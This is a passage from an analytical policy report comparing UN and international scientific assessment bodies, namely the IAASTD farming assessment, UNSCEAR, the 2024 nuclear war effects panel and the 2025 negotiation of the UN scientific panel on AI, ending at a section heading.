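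Much of the passage was about ownership and law. It warned that patents could raise costs, stop farmers from saving seed, and keep independent researchers from getting material for long-term studies. A farmer who grew GM crops might have to compensate an organic neighbour whose harvest lost its certification, and a conventional farmer might owe money to a seed company if its genes turned up in the field. The passage favoured research that started from problems local people had identified, with more money for breeding projects that involved farmers.

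### Why the companies left

On 26 October 2007, CropLife International, the trade body for pesticide and biotechnology companies, wrote to the head of the FAO "to disassociate itself from this assessment project", according to GM Freeze, a British campaign group. The press reported the withdrawal in January 2008. Adam (2008) reported in *The Guardian* that Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF had resigned after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops. Scoones says Monsanto had not been directly involved.

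CropLife said its members could not get industry's views into the drafts. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist who had helped to write the synthesis section on biotechnology, gave a fuller explanation in *New Scientist*, which Scoones quotes. She complained of "blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies" and said that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis." She thought the authors had failed to separate participants' perceptions from scientific facts.

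Watson replied that the companies had left before the final version was agreed. In FarmingUK's *Biotech companies desert international agriculture project*, he offered to discuss any evidence that the text was biased. Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* said more bluntly that the companies disliked the findings of lead authors they had helped to select. Another member of the original five-person team on biotechnology, writing in GMWatch's *The row over the IAASTD report*, thought the episode showed how hard it is to give up "strongly-held and profitable beliefs".

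Nature's editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) criticised both sides. It said the companies were wrong to withdraw, and that most farm scientists and policymakers agreed that biotechnology alone could not reduce hunger and poverty. But it also called the draft chapter "over-cautious and unbalanced" (passage reproduced in ibiblio, 2008).

The approved summary partly supports this criticism. It has one sentence on the yields of GM crops and several on patents and liability, and it does not discuss whether insect-resistant crops had reduced spraying or raised growers' incomes. But patents and liability were within the scope that the bureau had agreed, and they matter to a farmer deciding which seed to buy. Keith's objection to social science was therefore partly about which question to ask, since she wanted to know what the technology could do and many of her colleagues wanted to know who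 would benefit from it.

Scoones is the main source on what happened inside the assessment, and he has little sympathy for the companies. He calls Keith's appeal to scientific facts naive. He interviewed about 30 participants, and the groups he lists include NGO representatives and African authors but no company staff. His account of the NGOs' campaign partly supports the companies' complaint that others had shaped the text, and it is more persuasive because he does not favor the companies.

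### The plenary in Johannesburg

Governments met in Johannesburg from 7 to 11 April 2008. Every country present joined a statement that called the reports a "valuable and important contribution". Fifty-eight governments then approved the global summary, including Britain, which Scoones says signed up late. The United States, Canada and Australia joined the statement but did not fully approve the summary.

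Scoones reports that the United States had fought to weaken the conclusions. It said it was "unable to provide unqualified endorsement" because it had substantive concerns about every report. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of some assertions. Australia could not agree with all the assertions and options, and only "noted" the summary as useful. Ten years later at Katowice, four governments also preferred to "note" the IPCC's report. IAASTD's *Reservations on Global Report* (2009) shows that Australia and Canada also attached statements to the full report.

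Many NGO participants told Scoones that these governments' real reason was their support for GM crops. This explanation best fits the United States, which objected that two key findings did not properly reflect the range of new technologies. It also joined China, in IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, in denying that the biotechnology section was "balanced and comprehensive". But China, Brazil and India all approved the summary, even though their farmers were already growing GM crops. Three of Australia's five notes on the global summary were about trade. Australia exports a great deal of food, and the authors had warned that opening markets too early could hurt small farmers in poor countries.

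Other governments also used the annex of reservations. Nine African states, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda, thought a finding on new technology paid too little attention to the investment that developing countries would need to use it. Twelve countries, most of them in Latin America, stated that the paragraphs on trade must not affect anyone's position in negotiations. Recording these objections by country let the text go ahead without unanimous agreement on every passage.

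### What happened to the findings

The NGOs celebrated in Johannesburg and immediately began using the reports. In press releases, they called industrial farming "a concept of the past". Patrick Mulvany of the charity Practical Action wrote that the assessment proved that locally controlled, biologically based farming was "the only way forward". These claims went further than the summaries, which listed options without ranking them and described large and middle-sized farms as important targets for research. The claims also made it easier for critics to describe the assessment as a campaign document.

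The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group was unimpressed for a different reason. Its June 2010 review, *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development*, found much useful information in the reports and called the process instructive, but concluded that farm technology had been "a bridge too far" and that decision-makers had gained too little new knowledge for the money. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, this is a failure of relevance. The talks at the Bank had started with a question about the state of knowledge on GM crops, which both companies and campaigners wanted answered. The assessment answered a much larger question, and its few paragraphs on GM crops did not settle the original one.

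The joint statement in Johannesburg said that all governments needed to take the work forward, but it did not name a body to do so. The agricultural assessment had suggested strengthening existing scientific networks, or perhaps creating new intergovernmental ones, for subjects such as food security and emerging diseases. The IPCC returns to its subject in every cycle and can correct or defend its earlier work, but the assessment was a project with a closing date. The GEF gives that date as June 2009, 21 months later than planned.

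### Withholding endorsement

At the IPCC, a government that objects to a sentence can usually get it changed or removed. In Johannesburg, the United States and China rejected a whole section, but it stayed in the report with a footnote recording their objections. Readers can therefore see who disagreed, but officials who want to ignore the report can also point to those objections. Governments need no veto to withhold endorsement, and they lose little by doing so. The three governments could praise the project they had helped to fund, cite the parts they liked, and deny that they had accepted the rest.

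The companies had even less formal power, since only governments could approve the summaries. Their departure mattered because the assessment had based its claim to fairness on including everyone. Watson admitted that the departure would weaken the final report, and said a group that included everyone had been "absolutely essential". The walkout also removed people who might have argued for a fuller account of the crops' benefits, which made the companies' complaint about balance harder to answer. Scoones believes the walkout allowed some governments to pull back and support their industries. His explanation fits the order of events but does not account for the objections on trade.

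Companies are not states, so their withdrawal does not count as blocking in the strict sense, but any assessment that depends on interested parties taking part gives each of them a similar power. The annex in Johannesburg was open only to governments. Allowing authors to sign a dissent might have given Keith and her colleagues a reason to stay, and would have given readers the companies' evidence.

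## Nuclear weapons: a radiation committee in 1955 and a war-effects panel in 2024

Nuclear-armed states have tried both joining expert panels and voting against their creation. In 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries testing nuclear weapons, backed a UN committee on radiation and took seats on it. In 2024 Russia, Britain and France voted against a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, but the General Assembly created it anyway.

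### Fallout from the Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive dust from the explosion, called fallout, landed on 236 Marshall Islanders and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 nautical miles away. Several of the crew needed hospital treatment, and one died that September.

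India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing on 2 April. President Eisenhower's administration briefly considered one, but it wanted to keep its technical lead over the Soviet Union and saw no way to enforce a ban. The US Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955 to publish a report on fallout, which named iodine-131 and strontium-90 as the two most hazardous components.

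The harm from fallout was hard to measure because it was slow and widely spread. In 1957 a delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that strontium-90 thrown into the stratosphere took ten years on average to come down. According to the committee's records from that year, plants absorb it, people then eat it, and the damage might not show for a long time. Governments without weapons programmes had to worry about a risk that the testing powers understood better.

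### A committee of government scientists

In June 1955 Eisenhower approved advice that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was not in the American interest, except as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. On 22 June his government proposed that the UN pool the world's knowledge about how radiation affects health. India also wanted an international study, and that autumn the two countries took the question to the General Assembly with Soviet support.

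Britain co-sponsored the resolution. A minister told Parliament that delegates had adopted it unanimously in committee on 7 November (Hansard, 1955). Australia, another sponsor, told the UN General Assembly First Committee that the world's peoples needed an assurance of safety as atomic energy spread. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December, creating the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR).

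The resolution required UNSCEAR to collect reports from governments on radiation levels and the effects of radiation on people and the environment. The committee was also to recommend standard ways of taking samples, judge how useful each national report was, and publish a summary by July 1958. Its mandate did not include considering whether nuclear tests should stop.

One delegate complained to the UN General Assembly First Committee that the draft would prevent UNSCEAR from considering information that did not come from member states. The sponsors accepted some amendments, such as removing "if appropriate" from the requirement for a yearly report. But the final text still relied on what governments chose to send, although it also included states that belonged only to the UN's specialised agencies. A state that tested nuclear weapons could therefore influence the findings by leaving out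 a measurement, much as missing records later limited the WHO group on the origins of COVID-19.

The resolution named 15 countries, including the three testing powers, India and Japan, and each chose a scientist to represent it. UNSCEAR was unusual among assessment bodies because its members represented governments rather than serving in a personal capacity. They knew their countries' measurements and could ask for more, but the arrangement also let the governments responsible for the fallout help decide what the committee reported about it.

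### The 1958 report and the call to end tests

UNSCEAR held its first session in March 1956 and published its first full report in August 1958. Both sides in the argument about nuclear testing could quote the report. The committee found that fallout had so far added little to the radiation people received from natural sources, but warned that even very small doses might cause genetic damage and perhaps other illness, and that much of the strontium-90 had yet to reach the ground.

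The members' main political dispute was over whether the report's conclusions should call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. The Soviet delegation wanted this call, which suited Moscow because it had announced a halt to its own tests that March, just after completing a series. Most other members refused. The committee concluded that anything that reduced people's exposure would benefit health, and gave an end to contamination from nuclear explosions as one example. It added that controlling the sources of radiation required national and international decisions outside its work.

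This is an early example of a text that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. A government that wanted tests to continue could accept the conclusion, but it could no longer cite the UN to support a claim that the tests were harmless.

That autumn the UN General Assembly considered a resolution praising the report and asking UNSCEAR to continue. The sponsors saw no need to restate UNSCEAR's task because, as one of them told the Assembly's First Committee, the 1955 resolution had defined it "very comprehensively". UNSCEAR has continued ever since.

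### Did the committee delay a test ban or help to bring one about?

The historian Néstor Herran argues in a 2014 chapter that the United States and Britain used UNSCEAR to calm the public and turn a political demand into a scientific question. The timing supports his argument. The American proposal came in the same month as Eisenhower's decision against a moratorium, and the resolution gave the scientists nearly three years to report.

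Yet India, which had led the calls for a halt, brought the item to the Assembly together with the United States, and the Soviet Union, also campaigning for a ban, supported it. India and the Soviet Union may have expected the evidence to strengthen their case. Deflection explains fairly well why Washington wanted a committee, but it does not explain the unanimous vote. It also seems not to have worked for long, because UNSCEAR's measurements gave critics of testing figures that nobody could dismiss as one side's propaganda.

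The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, gives a more flattering account. It credits the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific grounds for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground.

The treaty's scope fits this claim, since it stopped the kinds of test that spread most fallout. But it fits an explanation based on verification equally well, because the three powers could detect most above-ground explosions from a distance but could not agree on the inspections needed to check for underground ones. A separate conference of experts in Geneva had studied detection in the summer of 1958, and the day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers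 a new reason to reach an agreement.

The UN's history, *United Nations and Disarmament 1945–1970*, dates the first proposals for a separate test ban to 1954, before UNSCEAR existed. The committee probably helped by making the health risk hard to deny, but there is little evidence that its reports determined when leaders signed. The reports did not persuade France or China, which stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

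### The vote of 2024

The UN last published a broad study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In October 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new one. The French text of the draft resolution, *Effets d'une guerre nucléaire et recherche scientifique* (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2024), lists 20 original sponsors, including Norway, a NATO member, and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Five of the sponsors were Pacific island states: Fiji, Kiribati, Palau, Samoa and Tonga. *Pacific push sees UN launch first nuclear war impact study*, by the Pacific news service PINA, links the region's support to the lasting damage from nuclear tests there.

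Ireland told the First Committee that the UN had not published a global account of the effects of nuclear war for some time, according to the United Nations' *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*. Ireland also described the panel as a one-time effort, which may have reassured governments that did not want to pay for another permanent body.

The First Committee, unlike other multilateral disarmament meetings, adopts resolutions by majority vote, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* points out. It approved the draft on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. The nine nuclear-armed states voted as follows.

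| State | First Committee, 1 November | General Assembly, 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | No |
| Russia | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | Abstained | Did not vote |
| India | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |

The proposal received eight fewer votes in favor in December than in November, while the number of countries that took no part rose from 16 to 25. The number against stayed at three, so the drop is not a sign of growing opposition. The December tally would have been enough to pass the proposal even under a two-thirds rule.

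France and Britain reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, but none did, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports the panel. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) shows that nine of NATO's 32 members voted yes, including Germany, Italy and Canada. Another 20 abstained, making up more than two-thirds of all abstentions. Most members would neither vote for a study that the alliance's European nuclear powers opposed nor vote against it.

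Opponents could also try to weaken the text by voting against parts of it. France, Britain and the United States asked for separate votes on the resolution or on parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The Assembly voted separately on three paragraphs of the preamble, and no more than four countries opposed any of them. If the First Committee had worked by consensus, the sponsors would probably have had to negotiate over each of these paragraphs. Twelve days before the Assembly's vote, Russia's objection alone had halted the talks on a science body for biological weapons.

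### Why the nuclear-armed states objected

Britain gave the fullest public explanation. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, its ambassador, Riley, said governments had long known the facts and had written them into the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament. He argued that a panel could not produce new evidence or bring a world without nuclear weapons any closer. He also called the panel's objectives "ill-defined and ambiguous" and hoped voluntary contributions would cover the cost.

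The point about new evidence would rule out almost any assessment body. It also holds only if existing research has settled the important questions. Since 1988, climate models have improved a great deal and the world economy has come to depend on longer supply chains. NTI, a security organisation that campaigned for the panel, says that the economic consequences of nuclear use remain "significantly understudied".

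Britain's later position suggests that the facts are less settled than Riley claimed. In October 2025, France delivered an *Explanation of vote* (2025) on other nuclear weapons resolutions on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. The three governments recognised the devastation of a nuclear war but rejected the implication that "any use of nuclear weapons would cause such consequences". Whether a limited exchange would have global effects is partly a scientific question, and the panel's mandate covers local and regional effects as well as planetary ones.

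Riley's complaint about vague objectives is stronger. The panel has to examine effects on the climate, health, farming, ecosystems and the economy, over periods from days to decades. With 21 people and about two years, it could cover too many subjects in too little depth, as the assessment of farming did.

Acheson (2024) reports in *From the Ashes of the First Committee* that the United States worried the study would "be used to promote political goals". Acheson, who edits a newsletter for disarmament campaigners, accuses most nuclear-armed states of trying to derail the panel. But she also hopes the study will help build momentum for eliminating nuclear weapons, which is the kind of use the United States feared. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, saw no good reason to refuse an independent study, according to the group's *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear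 War Effects Without US Support* (2024). Her response does not fully answer the American concern, because campaigners can also use sound findings.

Russia's reasons are harder to establish because Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the states that explained their votes. Britain and France also opposed the panel. Rebecca Johnson, a British arms control advocate quoted in BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*, called it ridiculous that her government had sided with Russia.

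### How the panel works

The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members in July 2025. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), he chose them from government nominees and people who answered a public call. They serve in a personal capacity. The table compares the panel with UNSCEAR as governments first designed it.

| | UNSCEAR, 1955 | Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, 2024 |
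|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | Unanimous | 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions |
| Members | 15 states, each represented by a scientist | 21 experts in a personal capacity |
| Who chose the experts | Each member state | The UN Secretary-General |
| Main task | Collect and evaluate reports on radiation | Examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war |
| Evidence | Mainly supplied by governments | Existing research and contributions from many groups |
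| Duration | Still at work | One report, due in 2027 |

Ana María Cetto, a physicist at Mexico's national university, chairs the panel. Andrew Haines, a professor of public health in London, represented it at the *Press conference on the 1st meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2025), so Britain's vote did not prevent an expert based there from taking part. Other participants included a supply chain specialist and a cancer researcher. The members cover seven fields, from atmospheric science to economics.

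Some members have also taken positions on nuclear policy. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair, is a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. The Japan Times quoted him as hoping to "influence nuclear states" through science, and as saying that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible unless states abandon deterrence. Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, also co-chairs the scientific advisory group of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

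These views do not show that either man will misread the evidence, and few experts on nuclear war have no opinion about it. But Tomonaga gave the governments that had voted no an easy way to question the report two years before they could read it. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the panel's independence from states protects its credibility with some audiences, but its members' public commitments may reduce its legitimacy with the governments it most needs to persuade.

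The panel first met in September 2025 and planned to meet every three months, with seven working groups reviewing published research and doing their own studies. Cetto spoke to the First Committee that October. On 30 April 2026, during the NPT's review conference in New York, the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes. It had another session scheduled in Geneva from 14 to 18 September and was still preparing its report in November.

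Outside researchers have added to the material. NTI has called for a new look at the economic and financial effects of nuclear use. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduces a collection of papers with a Nordic focus from a June 2026 workshop in Stockholm. Pugwash, a long-established network of scientists concerned with weapons, wants to connect the new research with decisions on reducing nuclear risk. The WHO is also studying the effects of nuclear war on public health.

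### What a majority cannot supply

The majority in the General Assembly created the 2024 war-effects panel and set a date for its report. It also let the Secretary-General choose the members, so governments did not vote on the names, although they later did for the UN's AI panel. The experts submit their report to the Assembly. UNODA's account of the mandate mentions no stage at which governments approve the wording, so outvoted states should not be able to remove sentences from the report.

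Information is harder to get. To estimate the effects of a nuclear war, the panel has to assume how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. Its estimates of how many people die immediately and how much smoke rises from burning cities depend on these assumptions. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight and reduce harvests on other continents. States keep their war plans and target lists secret, so the panel must build its scenarios from public sources. A nuclear-armed government can then reply that it would never fight such a war, without revealing how it would fight one.

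Secrecy hinders the war-effects panel less than it hindered the search for the origin of COVID-19. Data on crops, trade, climate and health are mostly open, and the panel can present several scenarios instead of choosing one. It also needs less help from governments than UNSCEAR, which could hardly have measured fallout without the cooperation of the governments that caused it.

The Assembly can spread costs on the UN's regular budget across all members, including those that voted no, but it cannot make them pay on time. Britain asked for the panel to be funded voluntarily to avoid adding to these shared costs. A general shortage of money is the larger danger. The United States owed the regular budget $2.196 billion in early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026), and the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse". The American debt can affect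 the staff and meetings the panel depends on, even though it is not a protest against the panel.

The panel also cannot make the nuclear-armed states take its report seriously. NPT News Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) urged the NPT's members to engage with the panel and with the WHO study, and to do more than mention the consequences of nuclear war in speeches. Britain, France and Russia are members, and they voted in the Assembly against the panel's study. When the report reaches the First Committee in 2027, a majority can welcome it over their objections, just as a majority created the panel, but each nuclear-armed government will still decide for itself whether to change its plans.

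## How the UN's scientific panel on AI was negotiated

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on artificial intelligence without a vote. Eight months earlier, it had created its panel on nuclear war over the objections of three nuclear-armed states. Under resolution 79/325, the AI panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish one summary report a year. To reach agreement, governments dropped a proposed oversight body of states, excluded military AI and left the panel to write most of its own rules.

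### From an advisory body to a mandate

Secretary-General António Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body in 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In September 2024 the advisers proposed a scientific panel. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) likens the proposed panel to the existing bodies on climate change and atomic radiation. The advisers also wanted a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work.

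Governments accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. They decided to establish the panel and left its terms of reference to later talks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had promised less in 2022, agreeing only to develop a science mechanism "with a view to establishing" it. A government that disliked the AI panel therefore had to attack its terms or reopen a decision of the whole Assembly. This mattered when the American administration changed in January 2025, three days after the first consultation.

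### How the talks ran

Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, led the talks as co-facilitators. They collected views and published a list of common elements on 28 February. Delegates then met nine times between 1 April and 11 June to discuss successive drafts, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

The co-facilitators controlled the wording. In a letter of 4 June, they explained that they had combined states' edits with their own "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The revisions they published in June and July contained no square brackets. In Nairobi, opponents of the geoengineering proposal had bracketed the entire text, but in the AI negotiations a state that objected had to persuade the co-facilitators or refuse the whole draft.

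On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one delegation probably did object. The UN's list of documents, reproduced in *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the Assembly adopted a text that differed from the July draft. The list has a covering letter for every earlier version but none for the fifth, so it does not show who wanted the changes.

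### The drafts compared

The table follows five clauses from the list of elements to the adopted resolution. Its entries for the first revision come from CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy.

| Version | Who appoints the experts | Role for a plenary of states | Military AI | "Non-prescriptive" | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
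| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | None | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 | None | Not mentioned | No | Voluntary contributions |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 | New "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year | Not in CADE's summary | No | Not in CADE's summary |
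| Revision 2, 4 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's "closed list" of 40 | Removed; experts update the Assembly once a year | Describes the Compact as non-military | Yes | Existing resources and voluntary contributions |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None; updates up to twice a year | Limits the resolution to non-military AI | Yes | As before, with donations made public |
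| Revision 4, 17 July | As before | As before | Limits the panel's activities too | Yes | As before |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As before, with "due consideration" for states' nominees | As before | As before | Yes | As before |

The draft changed most between the first and second revisions. In less than three weeks, the co-facilitators removed the plenary and the appointment committee and added the words "non-prescriptive" and "existing resources". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the new draft was less detailed than earlier ones. Governments that wanted more control over the panel lost the plenary but gained a limit on what the experts could recommend. The drafts do not show whether anyone traded one for the other.

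### Who should choose the experts

The zero draft divided the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. The Expert Committee would choose the research topics, assign members of both committees to working groups and oversee every publication, while the Advisory Committee would only "contribute".

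Several groups criticised this draft. Seven digital rights organisations and three researchers signed Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), which called the composition "government-centric". The signatories feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, argued that the panel needed members from industry, where so much of the expertise is. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, recommended a larger role for states, with a council of 40 governments alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

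In the first revision the co-facilitators tried to share the choice between governments and the Secretary-General:

1. Governments would nominate candidates for an Independent Appointment Committee, and the Plenary on AI would elect ten of them.
2. The Secretary-General would name ten more.
3. These 20 people would appoint the 40 members of the panel.

A simple majority of the 20-member committee would have been 11, so neither half could have outvoted the other. Governments would have influenced the choice of experts without voting on individual names, so no state could have campaigned in the Assembly against a particular scientist. But the process would have been slow, because states would have had to set up a plenary and hold an election before the committee could begin choosing experts. Competition between governments might also have just moved to the ten elected seats.

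The second revision replaced this with a simpler procedure, which the final resolution kept. The Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends a list of 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. The June draft called the list "closed", which implied that governments could accept or reject it but not substitute their own names. Later drafts dropped the word. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly objects to one person, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

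This process gives states more say than they had over WHO's group on the origins of COVID-19 or the panel on nuclear war, whose members an official appointed alone. But no single state has a veto, so a government that wants to stop an appointment needs a majority. To avoid defeat, a Secretary-General has a reason to consult widely before submitting the list.

Delegates spent the final weeks of negotiations adjusting the rules on who could serve on the panel. The draft of 24 June allowed no more than two experts of the same nationality and excluded UN employees. The July draft replaced the nationality limit with a limit on experts from the same employer or institution, and no longer mentioned nominations by states. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the adopted text, applies the limit of two to both nationality and affiliation, and restores "due consideration"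 for states' nominees. Without the nationality limit, the United States and China, where much advanced AI research takes place, could have supplied a large share of the members.

The rule on conflicts of interest also changed. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests when nominated, the second revision only encouraged them to, and the third required disclosure again. Members must now keep their declarations up to date, as the digital rights groups had asked in April.

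### How much guidance governments should give

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the main disagreement in his Council on Foreign Relations article. His bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and more involvement in nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any route for government influence, he writes. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the drafts fit his description. The Plenary on AI would have been such a channel, because it would have discussed the panel's work and given the panel "input".

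Developing countries could point to the IPCC, where governments help to set the questions. Most of them also have few AI specialists to study anything the panel left out. The plenary in the May draft would have been weaker than the IPCC's in any case. In CADE's summary, it has no power to approve reports.

The European Union wanted to protect the experts from politics. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate said on the EU's behalf that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. European governments had good reason to be wary of a plenary. A small group of objectors was then delaying the IPCC's timetable, and a consensus-based AI plenary would have let objectors do the same.

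Under the compromise, the panel's co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views" from governments. The experts decide what to do with those views. Governments cannot instruct them and do not approve their text before publication.

Developing countries got only part of what they wanted. Their bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), credited Kenya with representing it through eight months of talks, in a statement that Iraq delivered on the day of adoption. The group listed its priorities as training and technical help, a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the policy dialogue, and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". The resolution has a long paragraph on helping countries build expertise, and the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominees, but the intergovernmental framework was largely lost when the plenary was dropped.

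The co-facilitators changed the planned outcome of the dialogue in every revision, and the final version is weaker than their May proposal. The dialogue is a separate annual meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report to governments, companies and campaigners. In May the co-facilitators proposed that the dialogue should lead to a declaration by the Assembly whenever it was held in New York. The draft of 4 June replaced this with a chapter on AI governance in the later review of the Compact. On 24 June they went further than before and proposed a full resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In July they changed this to a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings", so the panel reports to a meeting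 that cannot take binding decisions.

### Distance from companies and UN agencies

Rich and poor countries agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke explains that industry pays for much AI research, which favours commercial applications over studies of AI's effects on society. Companies therefore received no reserved seats, despite CCIA's request for industry representatives, but their employees can still apply as individuals.

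Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own agencies. Oweke says member states wanted UN staff to provide administrative help but not to advise on the panel's methods or the content of its reports. Several UN agencies work on digital policy and compete for a shrinking pool of donations. According to Oweke, they fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates, and interpret the rules to suit themselves.

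This distrust shows in how the drafts' wording on the secretariat changed. In March the co-facilitators wanted the Secretary-General to set up "a Secretariat" drawing on his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. From June onwards the text asked only for "appropriate Secretariat support" and named none of the three. The adopted version mentions a working group that brings together many UN agencies. This kept any single agency from controlling the panel, but also left it without an organisation whose main job is to support it.

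### What the United States and China said

The United States let the AI panel through by staying silent at the August meeting. The UN's account of the meeting records no American statement on the panel, though the United States could easily have forced a vote. At the same meeting, its delegate requested one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

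The public documents do not show what American diplomats said during the informal talks, because the drafts and the co-facilitators' letters do not attribute positions to any country. The final text gave the panel no power to make recommendations, no new money and no role in military matters, limits that a government wary of the UN might welcome. An American objection would also have been unlikely to defeat a panel that nearly every other country supported.

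The United States became more outspoken within a month. At the General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected shared international governance of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The State Department told NBC that it would promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". President Trump told the same meeting that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part in an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States formally objected to the panel's establishment in February 2026, but by then the panel's members were about to take up their posts.

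At an event in early May, while the talks were under way, China's ambassador stressed help for developing countries and "the central role of the UN" in governing AI, but did not mention the panel (Fu, *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2025). He also promoted a group of supportive countries that China had founded with Zambia. In August, China joined the Group of 77's statement, publicly backing its call for a strong intergovernmental framework. China had taken a similar position during the talks on the Compact, when it worked with the Group of 77 to promote state-centred governance, sovereignty and non-interference, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

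A month after the resolution was adopted, Ma (2025) praised it in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* and called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. He said this work must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". But China had also proposed an alternative in July 2025, while delegates in New York were finishing the text. Ma expected this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to complement the UN dialogue.

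China had less reason than the United States to resist a UN panel, because a forum in which developing countries have a majority suits its diplomacy. Its statements do not show how it would respond if the experts asked for information about Chinese models.

### How the military exclusion grew

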